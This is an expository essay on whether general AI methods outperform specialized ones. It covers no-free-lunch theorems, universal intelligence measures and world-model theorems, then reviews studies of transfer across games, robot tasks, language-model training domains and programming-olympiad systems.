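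Researchers developed this method around 2000, when AI was supposedly between general methods. It uses the kind of heuristic search that Newell and Simon pioneered, and it works across domains, although a person still has to describe each one. Geffner builds planners himself and gives no count of papers to show how large the shift was. But the contests support him to some extent, because chess and Go are very well-defined problems. His account also suggests why general algorithms could improve so much without settling the question about steering. Researchers had set aside tasks where most of the difficulty is in working out what the problem is, as it often is in a lawsuit or a political campaign.

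### What can be said for the usual story

Participants on different sides noticed a change around 1970. Rich wrote in her textbook that one of the few firm results of AI's first twenty years was that "intelligence requires knowledge". Haigh, who rejects the idea of a first AI winter, reports that insiders' histories agree on a shift of emphasis from reasoning to the representation of knowledge. The ACM called its 1968 course "artificial intelligence and heuristic programming", and ten years later it listed knowledge representation and search among the main topics. Even Newell granted that research on domain knowledge had expanded greatly.

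Funding rose and fell with the emphasis on domain knowledge in the 1980s. Senator, in *Implications for AI Research*, defends the idea of booms and busts and argues that a bust affects research funding and the choice of research topics as well as commercial investment. The elite laboratories also had more influence than their size suggests. The eight people who wrote the 1970s textbooks all had degrees from MIT or Stanford, so a change of view at those two universities could change what students learned everywhere else. A defender of the pendulum account can reasonably say that it describes what leading researchers found exciting, and that the continued, less prominent work of chess programmers doesn't refute it.

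That defence works for the shift from reasoning to knowledge around 1970, the boom and slump in expert systems, and the rise of neural networks in the 2010s, but it does not make them a regular alternation. Newell thought disputes kept returning because they reflected permanent questions about nature, such as whether things are continuous or discrete, and he saw no steady refinement from one round to the next. He described AI's first 25 years as "accumulation and assimilation", with new methods joining the old ones instead of replacing them.

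Learning has led for more than a decade, but there are at most two past reversals to suggest that hand-written knowledge will therefore return. They were some forty years apart, and for about half of that time no single approach was clearly in the lead. The second reversal also didn't bring back the methods that the first had displaced. The general methods of the 1950s searched through problems that people had described for them, while today's learn from data, and in 1960 the people working on learning were mostly Newell and Simon's rivals.

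## What theorems say about general methods

The history of AI cannot show how general a method could be in principle, because researchers have tried only a few methods on a few kinds of problem. Some theorems, however, cover every possible method. The best known are called the "no free lunch" theorems. Some researchers, including Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), cite them to argue that AI should specialize. The theorems are narrower than this argument suggests, and a very small example is enough to prove their main idea.

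### Three inputs and eight functions

Suppose there are only three inputs, A, B and C, each labeled yes or no. A learner sees the labels of A and B and has to predict the label of C. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible functions from inputs to labels.

| Function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | no | no |
| 5 | no | yes | yes |
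| 6 | no | yes | no |
| 7 | no | no | yes |
| 8 | no | no | no |

If A and B are both yes, only functions 1 and 2 fit, and they disagree about C. A learner that predicts yes is right under function 1 and wrong under function 2, and the reverse is true for a learner that predicts no. If both functions are equally likely, every learner is right half the time. The same holds for the other three combinations of A and B. More data would not help, because with 20 inputs, a learner that has seen 19 yeses in a row still has two functions left, and they disagree about the twentieth.

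Wolpert (1996) proved in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* that, for any two learners, there are in effect as many functions on which the first does better on unseen inputs as there are on which the second does. This applies even to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing several learners on data held back from training and keeping the best, so keeping the worst would do equally well on average across all functions.

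The result depends on treating all eight functions as equally likely. Suppose that functions 1 and 8, which give every input the same label, are each three times as likely as any other function. A learner that expects C to match A and B whenever those two agree is then right two-thirds of the time, and a learner that expects the opposite is right one-third of the time. If functions 2 and 7 are three times as likely instead, the two success rates swap. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that pointing out that some functions are more likely than others in the real world is therefore not enough to defend a particular learner. Its defender also has to argue that the more likely functions suit it.

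People can supply those assumptions separately from the algorithm. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) note in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* that the theorems treat learning algorithms as working from data alone, whereas many standard algorithms also take a model of the particular problem as input. The algorithm can then stay the same while the assumptions change, much as GPS kept its procedure and took a new list of differences for each subject.

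### Search without clues

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a matching result for search. A search method tries candidates one at a time and gets a score for each. Averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores, any two methods that never try the same candidate twice do equally well, so hill climbing finds high scores no sooner, on average, than a method that always heads downhill.

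Igel and Toussaint show in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that all methods do equally well on average if and only if shuffling any assignment of scores among the candidates always gives an equally likely assignment. Real terrain fails this condition, because neighbouring points usually have similar heights and a shuffled landscape would be a mass of spikes. Igel and Toussaint think that the problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it either. Hutter, a computer scientist quoted in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems* (2019), says that we usually don't care about the maximum of white noise. Korf's scores for the small Rubik's Cube were an exception of a sort, since they carried almost no information about the distance to the goal and so could not guide hill climbing.

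The search theorem also covers only methods that learn about a problem by trying complete candidates. Wolpert and Macready exclude techniques that discard groups of candidates based on partial solutions. Alpha-beta search discards chess moves in a similar way, so the theorem does not apply to it directly.

### Methods that favour short programs

If some functions are more likely than others, a general method needs an assumption about which ones. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, proposed favouring whatever a short computer program can produce. His method gives a program that is *L* bits long a weight of 2^(−*L*), drops every program that conflicts with the data so far, and predicts by a weighted vote of the rest. After 0101010101, a program that repeats "01" predicts 0. A program that prints those ten digits and then switches to 1 has to be longer, and if it is 10 bits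 longer, it has 1/1,024 of the weight.

If some program generates the data, the total error of Solomonoff's method stays below a limit that depends on that program's length, however long the sequence runs. The choice of programming language matters only by a constant factor, because a translator between two languages has a fixed length. But no computer can carry out the method in full, because no procedure can determine in every case whether a program will ever produce an output.

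In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side and gives a program *L* bits long a share 2^(−*L*) of the computing time. If a program of that length solves the problem in time *t*, Levin's method needs about 2^*L* × *t*. The factor 2^*L* stays constant as the problem grows, but it can still make the search impractical. If the best program is 100 bits long, about a dozen typed characters, and takes a millionth of a second, the search takes about 40 quadrillion years.

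A preference for simplicity also helps less with search than with prediction. A lock with a million combinations has a short description, because 20 bits are enough to specify the right combination, but a wrong guess gives no clue about the right one. Every method needs about 500,000 tries on average. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) showed that some methods do beat others if short programs generate the problems. But such locks are simple enough to remain fairly common, so the expected number of tries still grows in proportion to the number of candidates. Everitt and colleagues warn against making too much of this, because for a method whose description takes 100 bits, the proportion of candidates they can prove it should expect to try may be as small as 2^(−100). The difference between search and prediction still matters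 for steering, because a person who wants to bring something about needs partial feedback, which a simple world may not give.

### Simplicity in real data and in trained networks

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases* (2023), Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues looked for a preference for simplicity in actual data and networks. They measured simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. Almost all possible data is complex in this sense. Fewer than one in 500 possible lists of yes-or-no labels can be shortened by 10 bits or more.

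A network that predicts labels well can be used to compress them, because someone who has the inputs and the network needs only a little extra information to recover every label. Goldblum and colleagues added up the sizes of the network, the program that runs it and the extra information. For most of the real datasets they tried, the total was much smaller than the original list of labels, so the labels were very unlikely to be random.

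They then tested whether networks favour simple patterns even outside the field they were designed for.

- They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into small pictures with one pixel for each column, and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks predicted well, though neighbouring pixels had nothing to do with each other.
- They measured how probable the language model GPT-3 found various number sequences. The sequence 0, 3, 8, 15, for example, comes from the short formula (2 + *i*) × *i*. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula got longer, and larger versions of the model favoured simple sequences more strongly.
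- They generated sequences of two symbols with GPT-2 models that had random settings and no training at all. Repetitive sequences came up far more often than chance would produce.

The untrained models are the most informative case because they cannot have learned the preference from human writing, so it must come from the design of the network. This helps explain how one learning algorithm can work in many fields, and Goldblum and colleagues conclude that the no-free-lunch theorems should play no part in debates about how much to build into a learner. Wolpert replied to an earlier argument of this kind that a preference for short programs is itself an assumption about the world. He is right, but the experiments are evidence that the assumption suits many of the problems people care about. They are weaker evidence about problems in general, since people tend to collect data where they expect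 to find a pattern.

Being simple for a network is also not quite the same as being computable by a short program. Goldblum and colleagues note that transformers do only a fixed amount of computation for each input and fail on some problems that a short program with repeated steps can solve.

Later work suggests that a shared bias toward simplicity does not remove the need for more specific assumptions. In *The Illusion of Replacement*, a review of 186 papers on nine kinds of data, Rezaee (2026) found no evidence that language models have generally replaced networks with structure built in for one kind of data. In one experiment he describes, researchers removed the language model from three well-known systems for forecasting time series, and the much smaller systems that remained did as well or better. In another, researchers changed only the wording that described a network of connections,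 and accuracy changed by 5 to 62 percentage points, depending on the task. Rezaee selected the papers by himself, and his question, whether language can carry structure, differs somewhat from Goldblum and colleagues' question. One of his examples, TabPFN, supports their view. It is a network for tables that learned from a large range of artificial problems, and it also forecasts time series with only light adaptation.

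### Success across all computable environments

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter used the same preference for short programs to define intelligence itself. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they score an agent on how well it does in every environment that a computer could simulate:

score = the sum, over all environments *μ*, of 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*μ*).

Here *V*(*μ*) is the reward the agent can expect in environment *μ*, and *K*(*μ*) is the length of the shortest program that simulates *μ*. Legg and Hutter explain in *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) that the environments cannot all have the same weight, because there are infinitely many of them. They chose to give more weight to simpler ones. An environment whose program is 10 bits longer counts for about a thousandth as much.

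This choice makes an agent's score depend almost entirely on environments with programs of 100 bits or less, as *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out, although almost all environments need longer programs. Program lengths also depend on the programming language, and Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes a proof that a language can be chosen to favor any environment. If a language had a one-symbol command for "chess against a standard opponent" and needed very long programs for everything else, a chess program would rank among the most intelligent agents possible. Legg and Hutter suggest allowing only simple languages. They expect the choice among those to matter little for very capable agents, but they have not proved it. No one can calculate the exact score, because Kolmogorov complexity is not computable.

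The measure precisely defines general success at steering, but it counts only results. An agent could earn a high score with one skill that works everywhere or with a vast collection of separate skills.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved the theorem most relevant to the question about steering. Researchers use "world model" for many things, a practice that *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) criticizes. Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimates of how likely each action is to lead from one state to another.

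The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states must not change over time. Each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − *δ* times the best possible chance.

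If these conditions hold, an observer can work out the world model from the agent's choices alone. Suppose pressing a stiff button opens a door with some unknown probability. The observer asks the agent to choose between two goals for 100 presses: having the door open at most 60 times, or having it open more than 60 times. A competent agent picks the likelier goal. The observer then repeats the question with other numbers in place of 60. If the agent changes its choice at around 70, the door opens about 70% of the time.

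For a true probability *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*)) ).

| True probability *P* | Longest sequence of subgoals *n* | Shortfall *δ* | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 101 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 5,001 | 0 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 51 | 0 | 0.02 |

Even an agent that performs well below the optimum must have an accurate model if it can manage long enough sequences. Rare events are an exception. In the last row, the possible error is twice the probability, so the agent may know nothing about an event that happens once in a hundred tries. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no such model, since it has to know which button is most likely to open the door but not how likely.

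They tested the method in a small artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions, but the average error in the recovered model was still low. The error shrank at about the predicted rate as the agents mastered longer sequences. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot observe everything and to less general agents.

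The theorem is about what information an agent has, and does not show that the agent consults its model or plans with it. Having a model also does not make planning easy. The rules of chess are a perfect model of chess, but Shannon's calculation shows how little a player can do with the rules alone. The theorem does give some support to the idea that steering is one skill *within* an environment, because a small set of goals is enough to force the agent to learn the whole model, which it could in principle use for any other goal in that environment.

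A model that lets an agent reach many goals in one environment need not help it in another. An agent that could win at Go, lose on purpose or capture any chosen corner would have to contain a model of Go, but that model would be no use in a courtroom. Richens and colleagues add that adapting to new environments takes strictly more knowledge than reaching new goals in the same one. Suppose a car's warning light comes on whenever the engine overheats, and nothing the agent can do affects one without the other. The agent can reach every goal in that car without knowing whether the heat causes the light or the light causes the heat, but it needs to know this to adapt to a car with a broken bulb.

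Go, medicine and the law could instead be treated as parts of a single environment, the physical world. The theorem's conditions fit the whole world badly, since a dead patient cannot return to an earlier state and laws change. But if something like the theorem holds, an agent that can reach distant goals in all these fields would need an accurate model of each. Lenat and Feigenbaum believed something close to this.

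The more structure the fields share, the less of that knowledge it would have to learn separately. A good model of courts is a large part of a good model of hospitals or parliaments if all three mostly follow a few regularities in how people respond to one another, but not if each mostly follows its own rules and customs. Every theorem here is consistent with both possibilities. The no-free-lunch theorems rule out a method that works without any assumptions, but a general method needs only assumptions that hold in the fields where people use it. Finding out how widely one set of assumptions holds takes experiments.

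## General learning algorithms and the competence they produce

In 2015, DeepMind ran an early experiment of this kind, testing one learning algorithm on 49 Atari video games. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues described the program, called a deep Q-network (DQN), in *Human-Level Control Through Deep Reinforcement Learning*. DeepMind used the same network layout and training settings for every game but trained a new network from scratch each time, so it ended up with 49 networks that could each play only one game.

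### One algorithm, many separate players

A DQN takes the last four screens as input and predicts how many points will follow each joystick action. After every action, training compares that prediction with the points just earned plus 0.99 times the best prediction for the new situation. Suppose the network predicted 5 for firing, the shot earned 1 point, and the best prediction is now 5. The sum is 1 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.95, so training raises the prediction for firing. The procedure would work the same way for any game with a score.

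DeepMind's later programs AlphaZero and MuZero followed the same pattern. The Atari results are on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 100.

| Program | Games, each with its own network | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) | 49 Atari games | About 38 days of play per game | More than 75 in 29 of the games |
| AlphaZero (2018) | Chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go | 44 million, 24 million and 140 million games against itself | Beat a leading program in each |
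| MuZero (2020) | The same three and 57 Atari games | About ten years of play per Atari game | Median of about 2,040 on Atari, and at least level with AlphaZero at the board games |

AlphaZero won 155 of its 1,000 chess games against Stockfish and lost 6. Its chess network could not play Go, because it has 4,672 outputs for the ways to move a chess piece, while the Go network has 362, one for each point on the board and one for passing.

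Later programs learned much faster. By 2021 EfficientZero, a descendant of MuZero, could pass the human level on a typical game in a set of 26 after about two hours of play per game, though it still trained a new network for each game. The competence could be narrow even within a game. In 2017 researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle in Breakout up by a few pixels, and a program that had mastered the ordinary version played far worse.

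### One network, many tasks

In 2022 DeepMind described Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion parameters that played Atari games, captioned pictures, chatted and stacked blocks with a robot arm. Its designers turned words, images, button presses and joint angles into sequences of numbered symbols called *tokens*, and Gato learned to predict the next token. It reached at least half of the expert score on more than 450 of its 604 tasks.

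Most of the experts were programs that DeepMind had trained on one task each, so Gato largely copied a collection of specialists. In its designers' tests, the earlier training helped Gato learn some new simulated control tasks but gave no clear advantage in learning Atari boxing.

Later agents give better evidence of transfer. DeepMind's SIMA (2024) used the keyboard and mouse to follow plain-language instructions, such as "chop down the tree", in several 3D video games. On average, an agent trained on all but one of the games did nearly as well in the remaining game as an agent trained only on that game. However, each instruction took only about ten seconds to carry out, and moving through one 3D game is much like moving through another. NitroGen (2026), from Nvidia and several universities, learned from 40,000 hours of video of people playing more than 1,000 games. After some training on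 an unfamiliar game, it completed up to 52% more tasks than a network trained from scratch.

Robots show a similar pattern. The company Physical Intelligence reported in 2025 that its model π0.5 could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data. In the first stage of training, 97.6% of the examples came from sources other than mobile robots doing housework, including web pages and other kinds of robot. Performance fell when the company left out the data from other robots. The model therefore learned something useful from robots with different bodies, though all the robots were picking up and moving household objects.

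### Shared machinery or a store of skills

Large language models are competent at a much broader range of tasks than any of these agents. Developers first train them to predict text, then usually train them further with reinforcement learning.

Predicting varied text could force a network to develop mechanisms that are useful across many subjects. A story may require the network to track who has the keys, a computer program the value of a variable, and a list of chess moves the position of a bishop. All three involve updating a record when something changes. A network that learned one method for all three would have more capacity left for other things, and capacity is scarce. Meta trained the 8 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, on about 15 trillion tokens, or nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter, so the model cannot have stored them all word for word.

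A network with limited capacity has to compress what it learns, but it could do this separately for stories, code and chess. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud and colleagues suggested that a network learns many distinct skills, starting with those it needs most often. If it needs a few skills constantly and most of them rarely, its average error falls smoothly as the network grows, even though it acquires each skill separately. Smooth improvement across many subjects is therefore not evidence of a common skill.

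Changing what a system is trained on can help distinguish the two explanations, because practice in one field should improve performance in others only if the skills share machinery. If the skills are separate, they might even compete for capacity, so that practice in one field harms performance in another. Goldfeder and colleagues expect such competition, arguing that a system that covers unrelated tasks has less capacity for each.

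### Which kinds of text help one another

Hamidieh, Mackey and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, looked for such effects in 52 open models with between 70 million and 20 billion parameters. They sorted the training text into eight kinds, including code, mathematics, science and books, and compared the models on 11 tests. They started from a standard formula for a model's error:

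error = *E* + *A* / *N*^*α* + *B* / *D*^*β*.

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E* is the error that would remain however large both became. The exponent *β* determines how quickly the error falls as *D* grows. Hamidieh and colleagues let *β* depend on the mixture of training text. On a programming test, *β* was 0.45 for models trained on a full mixture and 0.18 for models trained without code. Ten times as much text would divide the part of the error that depends on *D* by 2.8 with the full mixture, but by only 1.5 without code.

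Mathematics improved the programming results too, and combining code with mathematics or science helped more than their separate effects would predict. Books and encyclopedias slowed progress on programming, and mathematics and books seemed to interfere with each other. Similar vocabulary or subject matter alone can't explain the benefits, because web pages and books are more alike than code and mathematics by a standard measure of text similarity, yet only the combination of code and mathematics showed a benefit. This is evidence for shared machinery, at least among formal subjects.

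The evidence is mostly observational, however, and the mixtures differed in only about two independent ways. Hamidieh and colleagues checked their estimates by training small models on mixtures they predicted would be good or bad for a given test. The good mixture beat the bad one in all six comparisons, but the predictions were less reliable in comparisons with an even mixture. For mathematics word problems, the mixture predicted to be bad beat the even one at 150 million parameters, the largest size they trained. On these tests, they measured how well a model predicts the text of a correct answer, which is easier than producing one.

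### What a coding model can still state

In *Probing the Knowledge Boundary*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared two 7-billion-parameter models from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family, one general and one specialized in programming. They questioned each model repeatedly about ever narrower topics, removed duplicate statements, and used another language model to reject anything that was not a real statement of knowledge. They then pooled the statements from both models and calculated each model's share of the total.

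| Subject | General model's share | Coding model's share |
|---|---|---|
| Deep learning | 57.7% | 42.2% |
| Machine learning systems | 61.4% | 40.4% |
| Probabilistic methods | 66.7% | 34.0% |

The coding model produced fewer statements than the general model in every subject, and the gap was widest in probabilistic methods, the subject furthest from programming. In that subject, 60% of its distinct statements passed the check, compared with 81% of the general model's. In the two subjects closer to programming, the coding model was more accurate than the general model at first but became less accurate than it as the questioning went on.

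The shares may not show that specializing made the model forget. In each row they add up to almost exactly 100%, so the two lists hardly overlapped, yet two models from one family surely know many of the same things about deep learning. The questioning probably reached only a small sample of what each model knew, so the shares may measure how varied a model's answers are more than how much it has lost. The cause of the difference is also uncertain. Yang and colleagues attribute it to reinforcement learning, but Alibaba also trained the coding model on more than five trillion further tokens, most of them code.

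### What reinforcement learning on mathematics carries over

Experimenters have more control over the later stage of training. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in different ways. One copy learned to imitate a larger model's worked solutions. Another was trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward only for correct final answers. The table shows each copy's percentage scores before and after training.

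| Test | Original model | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| Advanced science questions | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Questions about plans | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exams | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Following instructions | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |

The copy trained by imitation and the copy trained by reinforcement learning were almost equally good at mathematics, but imitation damaged several other abilities and reinforcement learning did not. Huan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning had also changed the network's internal activity less than imitation had. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) also reports that reinforcement learning on mathematics preserves a more balanced set of skills than imitation does, but that gains outside mathematics are limited.

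The planning result looks the most relevant to steering but is the least convincing. In its standard form, the test consists of yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions, so guessing would beat the original model's 10.7%. The original model probably failed to put many answers in the required form. Both kinds of training raised the score by more than 50 points, so much of the gain may have come from learning to use that form.

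In *When Domains Interact*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) also varied the training subject. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 problems from one of four fields and tested it on all four. The logic problems were about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. The numbers below are gains in percentage points.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Puzzles |
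|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

Training a model on logic puzzles about which islanders are lying improved its mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but almost nothing except logic training helped much with logic. If the fields shared one reasoning skill, training in either should help with the other. The researchers suggest that the model had already read a great deal of mathematics, and that any training of this kind brought that ability out. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found the same pattern. Mathematics, code and science improved with training in other fields, while logic, simulation and questions about tables mostly required training in their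 own. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found that even training on ordinary chat, with another model scoring the replies, worked nearly as well as mathematics training on tests of mathematics and code.

Answer format may also explain the apparent transfer from mathematics to science. The science questions had four options each, so guessing would score 25%, but the model scored only about 10% before mathematics training and 19.6% after it. It may have learned only to state its answers in a form the marking program can read. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) reports that training a model to find counterexamples raised its score on a set of 500 mathematics problems from 13% to 65%, and argues that format does not explain the gain. But a model of the same size and family started at around 40% on the same problems in the four-field experiment, so the 13% probably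 understates what the model could already do.

Training in one field can also reduce skill in another. When a model trained on science was then trained on mathematics, its science score fell from 38.3% to 25.4%. Mixing mathematics, science and logic from the start avoided this and produced a single model about as good in each field as the models trained on that field alone. One would expect this result if a network can hold several skills at once, whether or not they have much in common.

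Results from other studies differ on how far the gains extend. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found negligible transfer from mathematics to other subjects, and larger models got worse at logic puzzles. In *Breaking Barriers* (2025), models trained on code improved by 15.4 points on mathematics, and models trained on mathematics improved by 4.8 on code. In fields that depend heavily on knowledge, scores fell by an average of 0.3 points for models trained on either or both. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), practice at games raised algebra scores by about 22%, although the model hardly improved at the games. Differences in models and tests probably explain some of this variation. The weak results in knowledge-heavy fields are not surprising, since practising mathematics or code does not teach the facts those fields require.

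A method learned in one domain can sometimes transfer to another even when the facts cannot. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes a model that learned to write and run code while solving mathematics problems. The model then also used code more, and performed better, on questions about physics, biology, business and philosophy.

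### Training agents in one world and testing them in another

All of these tests consist of questions, so they measure steering only indirectly. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured it more directly, using five simulated environments in which a model issues a command, reads the result, and continues until it succeeds or runs out of turns. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model in one environment at a time and tested it in the other four.

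| Trained in | Change there, in points | Average change in the other four |
|---|---|---|
| An online shop | +57.9 | +4.8 |
| A search engine, used to answer questions | +14.9 | +5.9 |
| A crafting game | +47.3 | +6.7 |
| A house with chores to do | +65.4 | +3.1 |
| A grid world | +21.8 | −3.2 |

On average, the model gained 41 points in the environments where it trained and 3.4 in others. A smaller model gained almost the same amount in the other environments. Some individual effects on other environments were larger, in both directions. Practice with the search engine raised the shopping score by 18 points, because the model had learned to search for the important details instead of pasting in the whole request. Practice in the grid world cut the shopping score from 29% to 10%. The grid world lists the permitted actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend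 on the list.

Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, got worse results with an 8-billion-parameter model. They used the same shop and house, plus a box-pushing puzzle called Sokoban and a simulated laboratory. They report 18 pairings of an environment where the model trained with one where it did not, and performance in the untrained environment fell in 16 of them. After practice in the shop, for example, success at household chores dropped from 25.8% to 10.8%. Some of the decline was forgetting, since the starting models had already practiced somewhat in the shop, and in some cases in the house and laboratory too.

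A model that practised Sokoban kept more of its other abilities than one that practised chores, even though Sokoban is much less realistic. Liu and colleagues suggest that plan length and the amount of information the model has to sort through matter more than realism. They tested the second factor by adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall. With these details added, the model trained in the shop completed 17.8% of the chores instead of 10.8%. Part of the damage therefore came from relying too closely on how one environment was presented.

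### What would count as transferred steering skill

A test of whether steering itself carries over, as distinct from facts or formats, should meet at least four conditions.

1. It scores what the model brings about through a series of actions, not its answers to questions.
2. The new domain has different rules and a different interface, and the model has not practised it at any stage.
3. The model receives the facts it needs, and the experimenters check beforehand that it can give valid commands.
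4. A comparison model gets as much training in the same format, but without having to reach goals.

The mathematics studies fail the first condition. The two agent studies meet it and part of the second, though their environments are public and a model may have read about them. Neither includes the comparison in the fourth condition. The third condition matters a great deal in practice because the simulated house answers every invalid command with "Nothing happens", so a model that doesn't know the right wording can look as if it cannot plan. *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026) proposes a training method that would help separate skill at steering from knowledge of the subject. The method hides the material needed to answer ordinary questions in a computer's files, so the model has to explore to find it.

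Looking at single components of steering may be more informative than a total score. One component is changing a plan that isn't working. In an example from Xi and colleagues, a model trained on the search engine made its searches more specific after a failure. A model trained on household chores completed 92% of those chores, but when searching it repeated nearly the same search until it ran out of turns. This is only one case, but the second model failed at something that a general ability to steer should include.

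These agents were small and were trained in only one or two environments. The largest developers use many more but seldom publish what happens when they leave one out. Weak evidence suggests that training in more environments helps. Training in the shop alone raised the score in the crafting game by 7 points, while training in the shop and then in a second environment raised it by 10 to 16. But agents trained in the crafting game and then in a second environment got worse at household chores.

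## General models compared with specialized systems

Another way to look for a common skill is to compare a general model and a specialized system on the same task. If skills in different fields had little in common, the specialized system ought to win, because all its training and capacity go to one thing. A win for the general model would be weaker evidence for a common skill, because companies put far more computation and data into general models than anyone puts into a single field.

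A developer can specialize a system by giving a language model extra training in one field, writing a procedure for it to follow on one task, or designing a network around one kind of data, such as molecules. These approaches have had quite different results.

### o1-ioi and o3 at the programming olympiad

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is a programming contest for school students. In 2024 contestants had ten hours to solve six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has subtasks, some of which require a program to handle only small inputs. Contestants could submit up to 50 programs per problem, and their best result on each subtask counted.

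OpenAI entered a specialized system, o1-ioi, which it described in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). It began with o1, a general language model that had learned through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. OpenAI trained it further on hard programming problems and added a procedure that people had written for the contest:

1. Split each problem into its subtasks and generate 10,000 candidate programs for each.
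2. Have the model write test inputs, run every program on 256 of them, and group the programs whose outputs all match.
3. Rank the groups with a learned score and a set of penalties, tuned on problems from earlier olympiads.
4. Submit the best program from the best group, starting with the hardest subtask, until the 50 submissions run out.

The system scored 213 points out of 600, about the middle of the field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random for each problem would have scored 156 on average. When OpenAI raised the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362, just above the gold medal threshold. The model was therefore writing good enough programs, but the procedure for choosing which ones to submit missed many of them.

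OpenAI later gave the same six problems to o3, a newer general model, with the limit of 50 submissions back in place. It scored 396. OpenAI generated 1,024 answers to each problem and submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation, this time without splitting up the problems or grouping the programs. o3 often checks its work by writing a slow, simple program that is easy to get right and comparing its output with that of the fast program intended for submission, a method it developed on its own in training.

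Ratings from simulated contests on the website Codeforces show how much each change contributed.

| System | Rating | Share of human competitors it outperforms |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1,673 | 89% |
| o1 with extra training on programming | 1,807 | 93% |
| The same, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2,092 | 96% |
| o1-ioi with the full procedure | 2,214 | 98% |
| o3 | 2,724 | 99.8% |

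Specialization added 541 points to o1's score, 407 from the procedure and the rest from the extra training. o3 then gained another 510 points without the procedure, but it also had much more reinforcement learning, and the version that took the olympiad problems had more recent training data. OpenAI did not report a score for o3 with the old procedure, which might have raised o3's score further. The comparison shows that a general improvement overtook a specialized one, as Sutton would predict, but it does not show that the specialized one had become useless.

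Specialization returned two years later. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Nvidia ran during the 2026 olympiad, before the problems were public. The researchers trained Nvidia's general model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, to imitate another model's solutions to contest problems. They also wrote a procedure, GenCorrect, that generates 200 programs, submits ten dissimilar ones, shows the model the scores and repeats this up to five times. The system scored 535 points, against 498 for the best human contestant, in an unofficial, unsupervised run that used up to 760 of Nvidia's most powerful chips.

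It is hard to say how much of that score came from specialization. On single attempts at the 2025 problems, the extra training raised Nemotron's score from 45.5% to 59.4%, but GLM-5.2, the general model whose solutions Nemotron had imitated, scored 66.0%. GenCorrect made a bigger difference, raising the score of another version of the specialized model from 304 points to 502. Ficek and colleagues did not report a result for GLM-5.2 with GenCorrect, so a general model might have done as well. In the live run they also enlarged the final round to 1,000 programs. Five later runs with the standard procedure scored between 495 and 546, so the larger final round may have added nothing.

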